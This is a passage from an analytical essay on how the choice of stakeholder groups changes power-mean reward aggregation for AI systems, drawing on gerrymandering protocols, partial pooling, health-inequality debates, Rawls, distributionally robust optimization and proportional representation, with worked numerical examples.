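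A commission doesn't need territory, so a developer could appoint one to draw reward groups. The hard part is choosing its members. Suppose a lottery gives three of the six people a seat. Persons 5 and 6 both get one in only 4 of the 20 possible draws. In the other 16, again four in five, most members do better under X, and if they vote for their own interests they will choose pairs that make X win.

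California avoids this by giving the two main parties equal numbers of seats, whatever their support. A developer could reserve equal numbers of seats for people who would do well under X and people who would do badly, but it would have to identify them before the commission draws the groups. Stakeholders in an AI system also don't register with two parties, and the sides may change from one question to the next.

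### I cut, you freeze

In *A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes*, Pegden, Procaccia and Yu (2017) designed a districting method that needs no independent members. It adapts the cake-sharing rule in which one child cuts and the other chooses.

1. One party divides the whole state into districts.
2. The other party freezes one of those districts, redraws the unfrozen part however it likes, and passes the map back.
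3. The parties take turns repeating step 2 until no unfrozen district remains.

Each party draws about half of the final districts, but its opponent decides which of its drawings survive.

Pegden and colleagues prove that, with many districts and perfect play, a party with a share a of the voters wins a share 2a² of the seats if a is at most one half. A party with 40% of the voters wins about 32% of the seats, whoever goes first. The same party could win 80% of the seats if it drew the map alone, and none if its opponent did. They also prove that a party can stop its opponent from packing a chosen population into one district. If there are n districts and the population is the size of one of them, the party can keep that population to at most 2/√n of any district, which is a fifth when n is 100.

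The result about seats assumes that the parties can group any voters together, regardless of where they live. This is unrealistic for a state, but it suits reward groups, which don't depend on location. However, the proof concerns how many districts each party wins by a majority, and a power mean doesn't count majorities.

With six people in three pairs, whoever moves second decides the result, whatever pairs the first player offers. Suppose the first player wants X and offers {1,2}, {3,5} and {4,6}. An opponent who wants Y freezes {1,2} and redraws the rest as {3,4} and {5,6}. The first player can freeze either of these pairs but can't change them, so Y wins. If the first player instead wants Y and offers {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, an opponent who wants X freezes {1,2} and redraws the rest as {3,5} and {4,6}, so X wins.

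With many groups, the guarantee against packing could do harm. Packing helps badly-off people under a power mean with a low p, so the guarantee would help supporters of X spread those people across groups.

### Define and combine

Palmer and colleagues propose a shorter procedure. To make N districts, one party, the definer, draws 2N connected subdistricts with equal populations. The other party, the combiner, then joins neighbouring subdistricts in pairs and can't redraw them.

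They illustrate this with a simplified map of Iowa, which has 30 precincts, five districts and equal support for both parties. A party that draws the map alone can win four of the five seats, but under define–combine the definer wins three, whichever party it is. They also simulated congressional maps for every state with at least two districts, using votes from the 2020 presidential election. If a single party drew each map, control over all the maps could move 197 of 429 seats from one party to the other, compared with only 46 under define–combine.

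Part of this success comes from geography, because the definer has to build small connected areas. Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca, in *Supplementary Material for A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering*, also solve a version in which the parties can group any voters together. A definer with 40% of the voters then wins 60% of the seats, compared with 80% if it drew the districts alone. But a definer with a majority wins every seat, as it would without the procedure. Reward groups have no geography, so this less encouraging version is the one that applies to them.

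The procedure is also less balanced when the parties are choosing groups for a power mean. With six people and three final pairs, the definer's subgroups are single people, so the combiner decides everything. Doubling the population to twelve, with eight people at 8 and four at 2 under X, gives the definer a choice. The definer forms six pairs, and the combiner joins them into three groups of four.

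| Who wants what | Pair averages under X | Final group averages | X's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| both want Y | 8, 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 4 |
| definer wants Y, combiner wants X | 8, 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 | 8, 5, 5 | 5.71 |
| definer wants X, combiner wants Y | 8, 8, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 8, 5, 5 | 5.71 |

X wins unless both players want Y. This follows from the earlier result that, with population weights, merging groups never lowers a policy's score. If the definer mixes the badly off with other people, the combiner can't separate them again, and if the definer keeps them together, the combiner can still mix them. In BU Today's *Can Algorithms Lick Politicians’ Gerrymandering?*, Palmer presents the electoral equivalent of this mixing by the combiner as a benefit. If Republicans pack Democrats into subdistricts that are 80% Democratic, the Democrats can pair each of these with a subdistrict where Republicans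 have a smaller majority, and win both of the resulting districts. This undoes an unfair map for voters, but the same move would undo the grouping that protects persons 5 and 6.

A version suited to rewards would let the second player split groups instead of joining them. If the first player offered {1,2}, {3,5} and {4,6}, a second player who wanted Y could lower X's score from 5.71 to 4 by splitting the two mixed pairs into individuals. A second player who wanted X would gain nothing by splitting, because with population weights a split never raises a policy's score. This version favours equal policies by design, and the people sharing the job would have to accept that before they began. It also needs a reliable estimate of each person's reward, because the second player may create groups of one.

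## Aggregating individuals instead of groups

A developer who can reliably estimate each person's reward has a simpler defence than adjusting the groups, which is to put every person's reward directly into the power mean. In the six-person example at p = −1, X scores 4 and Y scores 4.5, so Y wins. These scores stay the same if someone merges departments, adds categories or changes a clustering algorithm's settings, because the formula contains no group averages.

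Aggregating individuals also restores the priority for the badly off that the developer wanted from a low p. Bakker and colleagues' consensus system did this, but for small groups of people who had all written out their opinions. Most systems have much less information about each person.

### What a developer can still choose

Without groups, the developer still decides who counts, how much low rewards matter and what the reward numbers mean. As earlier examples showed, any of these choices can make X win. Someone who opens extra accounts still gains weight in the aggregate.

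The choice of prompts also affects the score, because each person's reward is an average over many prompts. Suppose a policy gives person A rewards of 8 on questions about work and 2 on questions about health, while person B gets the reverse. With equal numbers of work and health questions, each person averages 5 and the policy scores 5. If three quarters of the questions are about work, A averages 6.5, B averages 3.5, and the score drops to about 4.55.

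One could apply the formula to every person on every subject, which gives 3.2 when the two subjects count equally. I think averaging within a person is easier to defend than averaging between people, since the person who gets bad answers about health at least also gets the good ones about work. That is still a judgment about fairness, and it is less convincing when one subject matters much more than the other.

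### How groups return through the estimates

Few people give enough feedback to estimate a personal reward reliably. The participants in Ali and colleagues' study gave 25 ratings each. Gordon and colleagues' annotators averaged about 31, and participants in the Collective Constitutional AI project cast about 38 votes each on 275 statements. Models therefore usually also use feedback from similar people. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The estimate for each person lies between that person's own average and a group's average.

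Suppose each estimate is halfway between the person's own average and the group's. The developer uses the groups only to make these estimates, then applies the power mean to all six.

| | True reward under X | Estimate with {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | Estimate with {1,2}, {3,5}, {4,6} |
|---|---|---|---|
| persons 1 and 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| persons 3 and 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| persons 5 and 6 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
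| X's score at p = −1 | 4 | 4 | 5.31 |

The last score is 6 / (2/8 + 2/6.5 + 2/3.5). Y stays at 4.5 in every column, so the cracked pairs make X win again, even though the objective contains no groups. In training, a small gain for person 5 now counts about 4.3 times as much as one for person 1, compared with sixteen times when the estimates are exact.

Pooling everyone doesn't solve this. If each estimate is half the person's own average and half the overall average of 6, the estimates are 7 for persons 1 to 4 and 4 for persons 5 and 6, and X scores 5.6. The result depends on whether the method mixes badly-off people with better-off ones.

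With the cracked pairs, Y wins only if a person's own answers get more than about 85% of the weight. In the simplest statistical model, that weight is n / (n + k), where n is the number of answers the person gave and k is the variance of the noise in a single answer divided by the variance of true rewards among the group's members. If k is 10, ten answers get half the weight, but it takes about 58 to reach 85%. This value of k is invented, so the example shows how slowly the group's influence fades, not that the three datasets above are too small.

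The developer can avoid part of the error. An estimate of 3.5 for person 5 may stand for a range of possibilities, say a 75% chance that the true reward is 2 and a 25% chance that it is 8. For person 3, the chances are reversed. The developer can average the reciprocal over these possibilities instead of taking the reciprocal of each estimate. The average is 0.40625 for person 5 and 0.21875 for person 3, which add up to 0.625, the sum of 1/2 and 1/8. X then gets its correct score of 4. However, the developer needs to know how much rewards vary within the group, and has to learn this from the same limited data.

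*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works available by mid-October 2026, describes the corresponding trade-off for groups. Finer groups can reveal differences that coarse ones hide, but each contains fewer people. If 1,000 respondents are spread evenly over two genders, five age bands and four regions, there are 40 groups of 25. An estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample and 10 points for one of these groups. Treating each individual separately is the finest division possible, so it leaves the least data for each estimate.

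Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling to steady the estimates, provided developers state the assumptions behind it. They also recommend reporting how many people are in each group, comparing coarse and fine estimates on the same questions, and including questions on which the groups agree, because a model that predicts differences on those questions is amplifying stereotypes. A developer who pools individual estimates could also check for the problem in the table by repeating the estimation with several different groupings. If the winner changes, the data are too sparse to support the claim that groups play no part.

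A score can be correct even when the estimates for individuals are wrong. In an example from the survey, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose option A, and a model predicts the reverse. The model is wrong about both groups, but its prediction for the whole population is perfect. Individual-level aggregation has the same weakness because the score doesn't depend on who has which reward. If the estimates for persons 4 and 5 are swapped, X still scores 4, but training will give the most weight to persons 4 and 6, and person 5 will get little of the priority that the objective is meant to provide.

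### The dispute over health inequality

Even if the developer solved these problems and knew everybody's true reward, some people would still object to ignoring groups, because they think an inequality is worse when it follows social lines. Public health researchers argued about this around 2000, when the World Health Organization (WHO) was deciding how to compare inequality within countries.

Christopher Murray, Emmanuela Gakidou and Julio Frenk argued in 1999 for measuring differences in health across individuals, without sorting people by income, race or anything else. *A Problem with the Individual Approach in the WHO Health Inequality Measurement* (Asada and Hedemann, 2002) quotes their main reason, which is that choosing groups mixes the factual question of how unequal health is with the moral question of which inequalities are unjust. Measuring individuals would keep the factual question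 separate and leave the causes for later research. Paula Braveman, Nancy Krieger and John Lynch replied in 2000. *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* (Alonge and Peters, 2015) reports their view that health inequity is a moral idea about differences between groups, and that only a definition of this kind should guide policy.

The WHO used the individual approach in its *World Health Report 2000*. In a critique of the report, Braveman, Starfield and Geiger (2001) compared the WHO's ranking of 44 countries on inequality in child survival with rankings based on the gap between rich and poor families, and found modestly negative correlations. They wrote that a health minister whose country did badly on the WHO's measure would not know where to start, because the measure does not show whether the sick are poor, rural or from a particular ethnic group.

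In an answer published alongside the article, Murray noted that children's risk of death in the Central African Republic varied widely even among families with similar wealth, partly because of local conditions such as sanitation and health services. A child in a community with a poor immunisation programme is in danger whether or not that danger is correlated with income, and a measure based only on income groups would miss it. Murray also pointed out that economists first measure income inequality across the whole population, then ask how much of it is explained by class or race.

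The 44-country comparison shows that the two approaches measure different things, which Murray did not dispute, but it can't show which matters more. Alonge and Peters recount a similar, earlier case. The Black report found that inequality in mortality between social classes in England and Wales grew from 1955 to 1972, while Le Grand and Rabin found that inequality in lifespan between individuals fell over the same period. Both findings can be right if differences within classes shrank by more than the differences between them grew.

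Asada and Hedemann give the clearest argument against relying on individuals alone. They imagine two countries, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Each country has two cultural groups of equal size. In country A, everyone in one group has a health score of 6 and everyone in the other has 4, because the state discriminates against the second group. In country B, half of each group has a score of 7 and the other half has 3. The average score is 5 in both countries.

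| | Individual-level score at p = −1 | Score from group averages at p = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| country A | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| country B | 4.2 | 5 |

The individual measure ranks the country that discriminates higher. Asada and Hedemann also reject the claim that measuring individuals is value-free. One can measure how much trees in a forest differ in height without any moral view, but then the result can't show that one forest is better than another. The WHO used its measure to rank how well health systems performed, so it must have thought that differences between individuals were bad. An AI system's objective isn't value-free either, since its purpose is to rank policies.

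The WHO later moved towards groups. Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the WHO, report in *Writing about health inequality* that it defines health inequality as a measured difference between population subgroups. The disagreement extends beyond the WHO. Eyal (2018) observes in *Inequality in Political Philosophy and in Epidemiology* that political philosophers and economists, unlike epidemiologists, usually assess unfair inequality between individuals.

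The dispute also applies to the six people. Suppose persons 5 and 6 belong to an ethnic minority that has long received worse treatment. Policy X gives each of them 2 and everyone else 8. Policy V gives the 2s to persons 4 and 5 instead. Individual-level aggregation scores both policies at 4. Anyone who agrees with Braveman will think X is worse, because all the harm falls on the minority.

Using the groups {1,2,3,4} and {5,6} with population weights does separate the two policies, scoring X at 4 and V at 5.91. But V now also beats Y, even though two people get only 2 under V. The group objective penalizes injustice between groups but not within them. Alonge and Peters suggest using more than one measure. A developer could do this by ranking policies on individual rewards and using group averages only when two scores are very close. Y would then rank first, and V would rank above X. Whoever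 draws the groups would influence only near-ties, although somebody would have to decide in advance how close two scores must be to count as one.

### Which groups have a claim

If groups matter morally, a developer needs a reason to count some and ignore others. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) treats the choice of groups as part of the theory of justice. Farmers can be divided into dairy farmers, wheat farmers and so on, and nobody can weigh the claims of every such group. Rawls therefore judges institutions from a few "relevant social positions", mainly the starting places that people don't choose. Everyone holds the position of an equal citizen and a place in the distribution of income and wealth. Sex, race and culture also count when a society bases unequal rights on them.

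Rawls mostly doesn't count occupations as relevant social positions, because he assumes that people enter them voluntarily. In his view, people in an industry that loses from free trade have no complaint if free trade is best from the standpoint of equal citizens or the least advantaged. By this reasoning, grouping an AI system's stakeholders by department would be hard to justify, even if existing records make it convenient.

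Rawls admits that the least advantaged group is hard to identify, and says that "any procedure is bound to be somewhat ad hoc". One option is to take a position such as the unskilled worker and include everyone with about the same income and wealth or less. Another is to include everyone with less than half the median. Applied to rewards, the second rule makes persons 5 and 6 the least advantaged under X, where the median is 8. Under Y nobody falls below half the median, so the group is empty.

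The analogy with AI systems has limits. Rawls was concerned with the basic institutions of a society. He compared people by their rights, opportunities, income and wealth, and chose to leave out how satisfied they were. The rewards in a power mean are closer to satisfaction. A developer who cites Rawls to defend applying maximin to rewards keeps his priority for the worst off but changes what it applies to and how people are compared.

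The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, gives a different reason to compare groups. She discusses the legal scholar Owen Fiss, who read the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution as protecting equality of status. Others read it as requiring only that officials treat like cases alike, which Fiss thought could leave serious disadvantages in place or even reinforce them. Young agrees that treating unequal status as an injustice means thinking about harm to social groups, but she criticises Fiss for describing such groups too much as if they were natural things.

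That criticism makes a fixed list of groups harder to defend. If social groups aren't natural units, a developer can't justify the list by copying the categories on a form, and has to explain what harm to people's status each category is supposed to track. Clustering people by their preferences doesn't explain this either, since people can share a taste for short answers without sharing any disadvantage.

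### A guarantee for every large group

A developer can also take a middle way between ignoring groups and choosing a few of them, by protecting every possible group above a certain size. Suppose the developer considers every group that contains at least a third of the six people, and wants the lowest group average to be as high as possible. There are 57 such groups, each with two or more members, but the developer doesn't have to check them all, because the lowest average among them is the average of the two worst-off people.

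Among groups of exactly two people, the two with the lowest rewards have the lowest average, because replacing either of them with anyone else can't lower it. Adding more people can't lower it either, because everyone else has a reward at least as high as theirs. The same proof works for any population and any minimum group size.

Under X the worst-off third averages 2, and under Y it averages 4.5, so Y is preferred. Unlike a partition, this guarantee covers overlapping groups. Person 5 might be a woman, a night worker and an immigrant, and each of these groups is protected if it is large enough. The guarantee also applies to partitions. If every group in a partition has at least two members, no power mean of the group averages can be lower than the average of the two worst-off people.

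Unlike the subgroup audits of Kearns and colleagues, this guarantee can cover every large enough set of people, because it doesn't require groups to be equal. It only requires choosing the policy that does best for the worst-off group of the required size.

The result depends heavily on that size.

| Smallest group covered | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 2 | 4.5 | Y |
| 2 people | 2 | 4.5 | Y |
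| 3 people | 4 | 4.5 | Y |
| 4 people | 5 | 4.5 | X |
| 5 people | 5.6 | 4.5 | X |
| 6 people | 6 | 4.5 | X |

Aggregating individuals instead of groups still requires the developer to choose a threshold, which is the share of worst-off people whose rewards are averaged. A high threshold is riskiest for small minorities, because the average can look acceptable even when they do badly. If 5 people out of 100 have a reward of 1 and the rest have 8, the worst-off quarter averages 6.6. A single threshold is easier to fix in advance and debate than a whole division into groups, but no formula determines what it should be.

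A low threshold also has a drawback, because errors in the estimates start to dominate the result. Suppose 1,000 people all truly have a reward of 4.5, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what the developer would typically calculate.

| People included | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| everyone | 4.5 |
| worst-off half | 3.7 |
| worst-off third | 3.4 |
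| worst-off tenth | 2.7 |
| worst-off person | 1.3 |

The people at the bottom are there only because their estimates are too low. A developer who relied on the worst-off third could reject this policy for a well-measured one whose worst-off third really has 4. The objective then favours familiar policies over better ones that have less data. Partial pooling would reduce the noise, but it would also reintroduce the groups.

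Braveman's objection also applies to the guarantee. X and V both give the worst-off third an average of 2, so the guarantee doesn't distinguish harm that falls on one social group from harm spread between two.

### Training without group labels

Machine learning researchers have developed methods for this kind of guarantee, called distributionally robust optimization (DRO). These methods use losses instead of rewards, and a high loss means the model does badly on an example. An early version, Group DRO, minimises the average loss of the worst-off group and requires a group label for every example.

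*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) describes several attempts to do without group labels. One method minimises only the losses above a threshold. If the threshold moves so that a third of the people are always above it, this is the same as lowering the average loss of the worst-off third. A later method, Just Train Twice, trains an ordinary model, finds the examples on which that model has high losses, and trains again with more weight on them.

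Ignoring everyone below the threshold can leave them much worse off. Suppose a change to X would give person 5 one more point and take five points from each of persons 1 to 4. The rewards would become 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. The total would fall from 36 to 17, but the average of the worst-off third would rise from 2 to 2.5, so training would make the change. The individual-level power mean at p = −1 would fall from 4 to about 2.77, so maximizing it would rule out the change. Lokhande and colleagues make the related complaint that training only on high losses discards much of the data and reduces overall accuracy.

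Outliers are another problem. Suppose 5 people out of 100 answer at random, and the reward model gives them a reward of 1 under every policy. The worst-off twentieth then averages 1 whatever the developer does, so the objective scores good and bad policies the same. Removing such people is risky because someone with unusual views may look much like someone who isn't paying attention.

Lokhande and colleagues propose a method for cases in which only some people have disclosed their group. It needs the approximate size of each group and repeats three steps:

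1. Among all the ways of assigning the remaining people that fit the known labels and sizes, find the one that makes the worst-off group look worst.
2. Give more weight to the groups with high losses under that assignment.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.

If the true assignment is among those considered, the true worst-off group can't do worse than the method assumes. With two groups of known proportions and 1,000 people, the true assignment is included at least 98.6% of the time if the group sizes can vary by five percentage points. The method also doesn't require guessing anyone's race or gender, and such guesses could be wrong or invade people's privacy.

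In the six-person example, a single label can change the outcome. Suppose the developer knows only that two of the six belong to a minority. In the worst case they are persons 5 and 6, so X scores 2 and Y wins. If person 1 then discloses that they belong to the minority, X's worst possible average rises to 5, and X wins. The method is now more accurate about the minority, but it no longer protects persons 5 and 6. The developer has to decide whether to protect that social group or whoever is worst off.

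The method also needs more computation, because its first step solves an optimisation problem over everybody's possible group memberships, and this step is repeated throughout training. Just Train Twice is simpler, but if its first model fails to find the right examples, the error carries over to the second.

### Groups that can claim a share

Some guarantees in social choice theory depend on what a group agrees on, as well as its size. They suit decisions with several winners, such as choosing a list of principles for an AI system. Suppose the six people must choose three principles. Persons 1 to 4 approve of A, B and C, while persons 5 and 6 approve of D and E. Counting approvals selects A, B and C, so persons 5 and 6 get none of the principles they approve of.

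A condition called justified representation rules this out. With three places for six people, there is one place for every two people, so whenever two people approve of the same principle, at least one of them must approve of something on the final list. The list A, B and D meets this condition. Nobody has to register a group, because the approvals show who agrees with whom.

The condition is weak because the list A, D and E also meets it, even though four of the six people get only one principle. A stronger condition, the core, rules out that list. It requires that no group can take its proportional share of the places and fill them in a way that all its members prefer. Persons 1 to 4 are entitled to two places and would all prefer to fill them with A and B.

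Justified representation is easy to check. For each principle left off the list, one counts its supporters who approve of nothing on the list. The obvious way to check the core is to compare the list with every alternative that some group is large enough to be entitled to. The 275 statements in the Collective Constitutional AI project allow more than 500 quadrillion possible lists of ten.

The core has a surprising connection with the power mean. Suppose a system can follow different policies at different times, so that the developer chooses a mixture. The mixture with the highest geometric mean of individual rewards (p = 0) is always in the core, provided no reward is negative. Let r_i be person i's expected reward under this mixture, and s_i the reward under any other. A small step towards the other mixture changes the sum of the logarithms in proportion to the sum of (s_i − r_i) / r_i.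 At the maximum this can't be positive, so for N people

s_1 / r_1 + s_2 / r_2 + … + s_N / r_N ≤ N.

Suppose a group of n people could control the system for n/N of the time, the group's share, and all do better than before, even with no reward for the rest of the time. Then n/N × s_i would exceed r_i for each of them, so each s_i / r_i would be greater than N/n. These n terms alone would add up to more than N, which is impossible.

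For example, suppose one policy gives persons 1 to 4 a reward of 9 and persons 5 and 6 a reward of 0, and another does the reverse. The geometric mean of expected rewards is highest if the system follows the first policy two thirds of the time, which gives persons 1 to 4 an expected reward of 6 and persons 5 and 6 an expected reward of 3. Maximin would divide the time equally and give everyone 4.5, but persons 1 to 4 could object that they would get 6 from their two thirds of the time.

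So protecting each group's share can conflict with giving priority to the worst-off, and a developer who chose p = −1 for the sake of persons 5 and 6 may not want the core's guarantee. The guarantee also requires repeated decisions. An office assistant can put different people's requests first on different days, but a hospital that uses an AI system to choose the site of a new clinic has to pick one district.

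## Publishing the groups for contestation

Aggregating individuals requires a reliable estimate of each person's reward, and many developers will not have these estimates. If they use groups instead, they can publish the partition and let the people it affects challenge it. Persons 5 and 6 have good reason to object to a partition that averages their rewards with those of persons 3 and 4, but they can object only if they know about it.

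### Disclosure and contestation

Disclosure only gives people information. For a challenge to change anything, someone needs standing (the right to bring it), and a body other than the developer has to decide it by a deadline and have the power to change the objective. Two American disputes over voting districts show how much these conditions matter.

Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that the state's 2021 and 2022 congressional maps unduly favoured Republicans. The challengers had standing and the court agreed with them, but the second ruling came after the 2022 primary, and the process for replacing the map stalled. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou, 2026) describes how the 2022 map was therefore used for two elections. The US Supreme Court later vacated the ruling against it.

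Utah's Proposition 4, a 2018 ballot measure, banned partisan gerrymandering and let private parties sue to enforce the ban. On 10 November 2025, the last day for settling the 2026 districts, state judge Gibson (2025), in *Ruling and Order*, blocked the Legislature's new map, Map C, and adopted one that the plaintiffs had proposed. JURIST's *Republican led Utah redistricting challenge fails, giving Democrats a 2026 edge* (2026) reports that a challenge to the replacement failed. As of December 2026, the state's Supreme Court still had a redistricting case before it, according to KSL's *Utah Supreme Court justice who signed Proposition 4 repeal petition will stay*.

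Every stakeholder in an AI system, and anyone the developer left out, could have standing to contest the groups. The deadline for objections should fall before the main training run, because a developer who has already paid for training has a strong reason to defend the result. If the developer only has to answer complaints, persons 5 and 6 can win the argument and still get a reward of 2.

### What a useful disclosure contains

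Suppose the developer groups the six people by department, as {1,2}, {3,5} and {4,6}, and selects policy X. The disclosure might look like this, with some details invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| membership rule | department in the staff records on 1 March |
| group sizes | A: 2, B: 2, C: 2 |
| weights | one third each, in proportion to size |
| value of p | −1 |
| people left out | contractors, who have no department |
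| group rewards under X (selected) | A: 8, B: 5, C: 5 |
| group rewards under Y | 4.5 in each group |
| alternative: pairs by job grade | selects Y |
| alternative: one group of six | selects X |
| alternative: no groups | selects Y |

The membership rule lets people check which group they are in, and lets an auditor rebuild the groups from the records. Group sizes show whether an average rests on enough people. Readers also need the weights to recalculate the scores. The contractors need to know the developer left them out so they can challenge that decision.

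Each group's reward should appear separately because a single score can hide who gained. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to match the opinions of demographic groups, they gave the groups within each category equal amounts of training data. With their most effective method, every group's match improved on average, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened in every category, roughly doubling between Democrats and Republicans.

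In the example, though, the group rewards alone would mislead readers, because all three groups do better under X than under Y and X therefore looks better for everyone. Only the alternatives show that the result depends on the grouping, and the last row shows that Y would win if the developer didn't average within groups. A developer who lacks the individual rewards needed for that row should say so.

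A developer can also fill the list with alternatives that give the same result. Twelve of the fifteen pairings select X, so a developer could report ten of those and make it seem that the grouping hardly matters. Outsiders should therefore be able to name alternatives for the developer to calculate. Ohio allowed something similar, and members of the public submitted 104 maps. Herschlag and colleagues found that the median submission was reasonably in line with computer-generated maps but that some were extremely gerrymandered, so proposals from outsiders need scrutiny too.

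### The ensemble test

Moon Duchin, Jonathan Mattingly and other mathematicians have developed a way to compare a voting map with thousands of alternatives instead of a few. *Spanning Trees and Redistricting* (2022) defines an ensemble as a random sample of plans and reports that lawyers had used ensemble evidence in at least 11 court cases since the 2020 census. In Ohio, Herschlag and colleagues worked roughly as follows.

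1. They wrote down the rules for an admissible map, such as nearly equal populations, connected districts and limits on splitting counties.
2. An algorithm made long series of random changes to maps, favouring those that fit the rules well. Four independent runs gave similar results, which suggests that the sample did not depend on where each run started.
3. They tuned the sample until its maps resembled the official ones in compactness and in how often they split towns.
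4. They applied the votes from 31 past statewide contests to every map and counted the seats each party would win.
5. They checked where the official maps fell in the resulting range.

Democrats received about 48% of the vote in Ohio's 2018 race for governor. With those votes, the map adopted in 2025 gives them three of the state's 15 seats, while the sampled maps typically give them five to eight. Herschlag and colleagues also measured symmetry, which is whether the two parties would win the same number of seats with the same share of the vote. Only 4 of 20,000 sampled maps were less symmetric than the 2025 map.

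The third step involved some guesswork because the legislature had never stated its nonpartisan criteria, so the researchers had to infer them from its maps. If an AI developer publishes the membership rule and the reasons for it, challengers don't have to infer them.

The Utah case shows how much the choice of admissible maps matters. The plaintiffs' expert, Jowei Chen, generated 10,000 maps that followed Proposition 4's criteria, and Gibson found Map C more Republican than over 99% of the maps expected without political considerations. The Daily Beast's *Utah Judge Kills GOP Power Grab Plot* quotes Chen's figure of 99.94%. An expert for the Legislature had produced a rival set of maps with an algorithm meant to minimise county splits, but had excluded Salt Lake County from the definition of "county". The Legislature had also passed a law making one measure of bias decisive. Gibson found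 that this measure would disqualify most maps with a single Democratic district, and blocked the law.

Besides the ensemble, Gibson relied on the fact that the consultant who drew Map C had partisan data on the screen while drawing it, which Proposition 4 prohibited. Other courts have found it hard to say how extreme an outlier must be. *Recombination* (2019), by DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, recounts that ensemble evidence succeeded in lower courts in several states, but that a 5–4 majority of the US Supreme Court thought federal judges could not decide "how much is too much". *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) also notes that trial courts have found ensembles more persuasive than the Supreme Court has.

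An outlier's effect can also reverse when votes change. In November 2026 Utah's Democrats won one seat under the replacement map but could have won two under the Legislature's, according to *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat* (Schott, 2026). *How Utah's redistricting fight may have backfired on Democrats* (Roth, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from precinct results. In Ohio, Democrats won eight of the 15 seats under a map that appears designed to give them five. A party that spreads its opponents' voters thinly across districts can win every seat in an ordinary year but lose several in a bad one. A partition's effect likewise depends on the rewards and policies being compared, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each new version of the system.

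### When the outlier is the better grouping

The six people can be paired in only fifteen ways, so a reviewer can list every pairing instead of drawing a random sample. Three of the pairings keep persons 5 and 6 together. Under the ensemble test, a developer who chose one of those three would have to explain the choice, while one who separated persons 5 and 6 would look typical, even though only those three pairings show who is badly off under X.

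The packed groupings can become rarer as the number of people grows. Suppose that under X, eight of twelve people have a reward of 8 and the other four have a reward of 2. The twelve can be divided into pairs in 10,395 ways. Y wins only if the four badly-off people are all paired with one another, which happens in 315 of those groupings, or 3%. A challenger who treated the rarest 5% of groupings as suspect would flag every grouping that protects those four people.

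The test works better for districts than for rewards. A map that follows the neutral rules is a reasonable baseline for judging a map drawn to win, but a random partition of rewards is a poor baseline because it favours unequal policies, as the pairs drawn by lot did.

The choice of admissible partitions can also reverse the finding. Suppose persons 5 and 6 speak Spanish and the others English, and the rules allow only pairs who share a language. This leaves only the three packed pairings, which are also the only ones that select Y. They made up one fifth of the original ensemble and now make up all of it. Someone has to decide whether the rules should include language, just as someone in Utah had to decide what counted as a county.

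An outlier therefore needs a reason, but it does not prove abuse. "Persons 5 and 6 do badly under X, and we wanted the objective to reflect that" is a good reason, and an auditor with the individual rewards can check it. The auditor can also run a more useful test by comparing X's score under the partition with its individual-level score of 4. X also scores 4 with the packed pairs, but it scores 5.71 with the department pairs. The difference of 1.71 comes entirely from averaging within groups, however common or rare the partition is.

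### What outsiders have done with published data

Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes from Collective Constitutional AI, together with the notebook they used to turn those votes into principles. They acknowledged the "researcher degrees of freedom" in this process, hoped that openness would help others critique the work, and suggested testing how sensitive the results were to such choices. Such tests would be a natural way to examine the two opinion groups, which came from clustering the votes, but nobody seems to have published a challenge to those groups. The lack of a challenge is weak evidence that the groups were sound, because the project was an experiment and a critic who found a better grouping could not have made anybody retrain the model.

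OpenAI released a similar dataset with *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set some aside after an internal review. OpenAI published aggregate statistics about the participants and admits that it did not check the final proposals with them.

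Readers learn more from it about whose feedback OpenAI used than about how a different grouping would have changed the outcome. The work focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. On average, participants agreed about 80% of the time with the model that applied the Spec, but here too an average can hide a minority. The average would be 80% if everyone agreed 80% of the time, or if four fifths of the people agreed 90% of the time and the rest only 40%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers, but that alone doesn't show how the company combines their choices.

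Outsiders have made much more use of the data from Community Notes, a fact-checking program on the social network X. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate the notes. X publishes the ratings daily, along with the code that decides which notes to show. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

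The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings. If people at one end of the viewpoint scale like a note and people at the other end dislike it, the last term accounts for the difference and the note gets little credit for helpfulness. A note needs support from both ends to score well. The viewpoint scale serves a similar purpose to a list of groups, though no one writes such a list.

The scale can also hide a group by cracking it, or splitting it between the two ends. Suppose 50 raters sit at each end, and at each end 40 rate a note 1 and 10 rate it 0. The average is 0.8 at both ends, so the note appears to have broad support. If the 20 dissenters all belong to one religious minority, the averages hide their shared objection because the scale measures a difference unrelated to religion.

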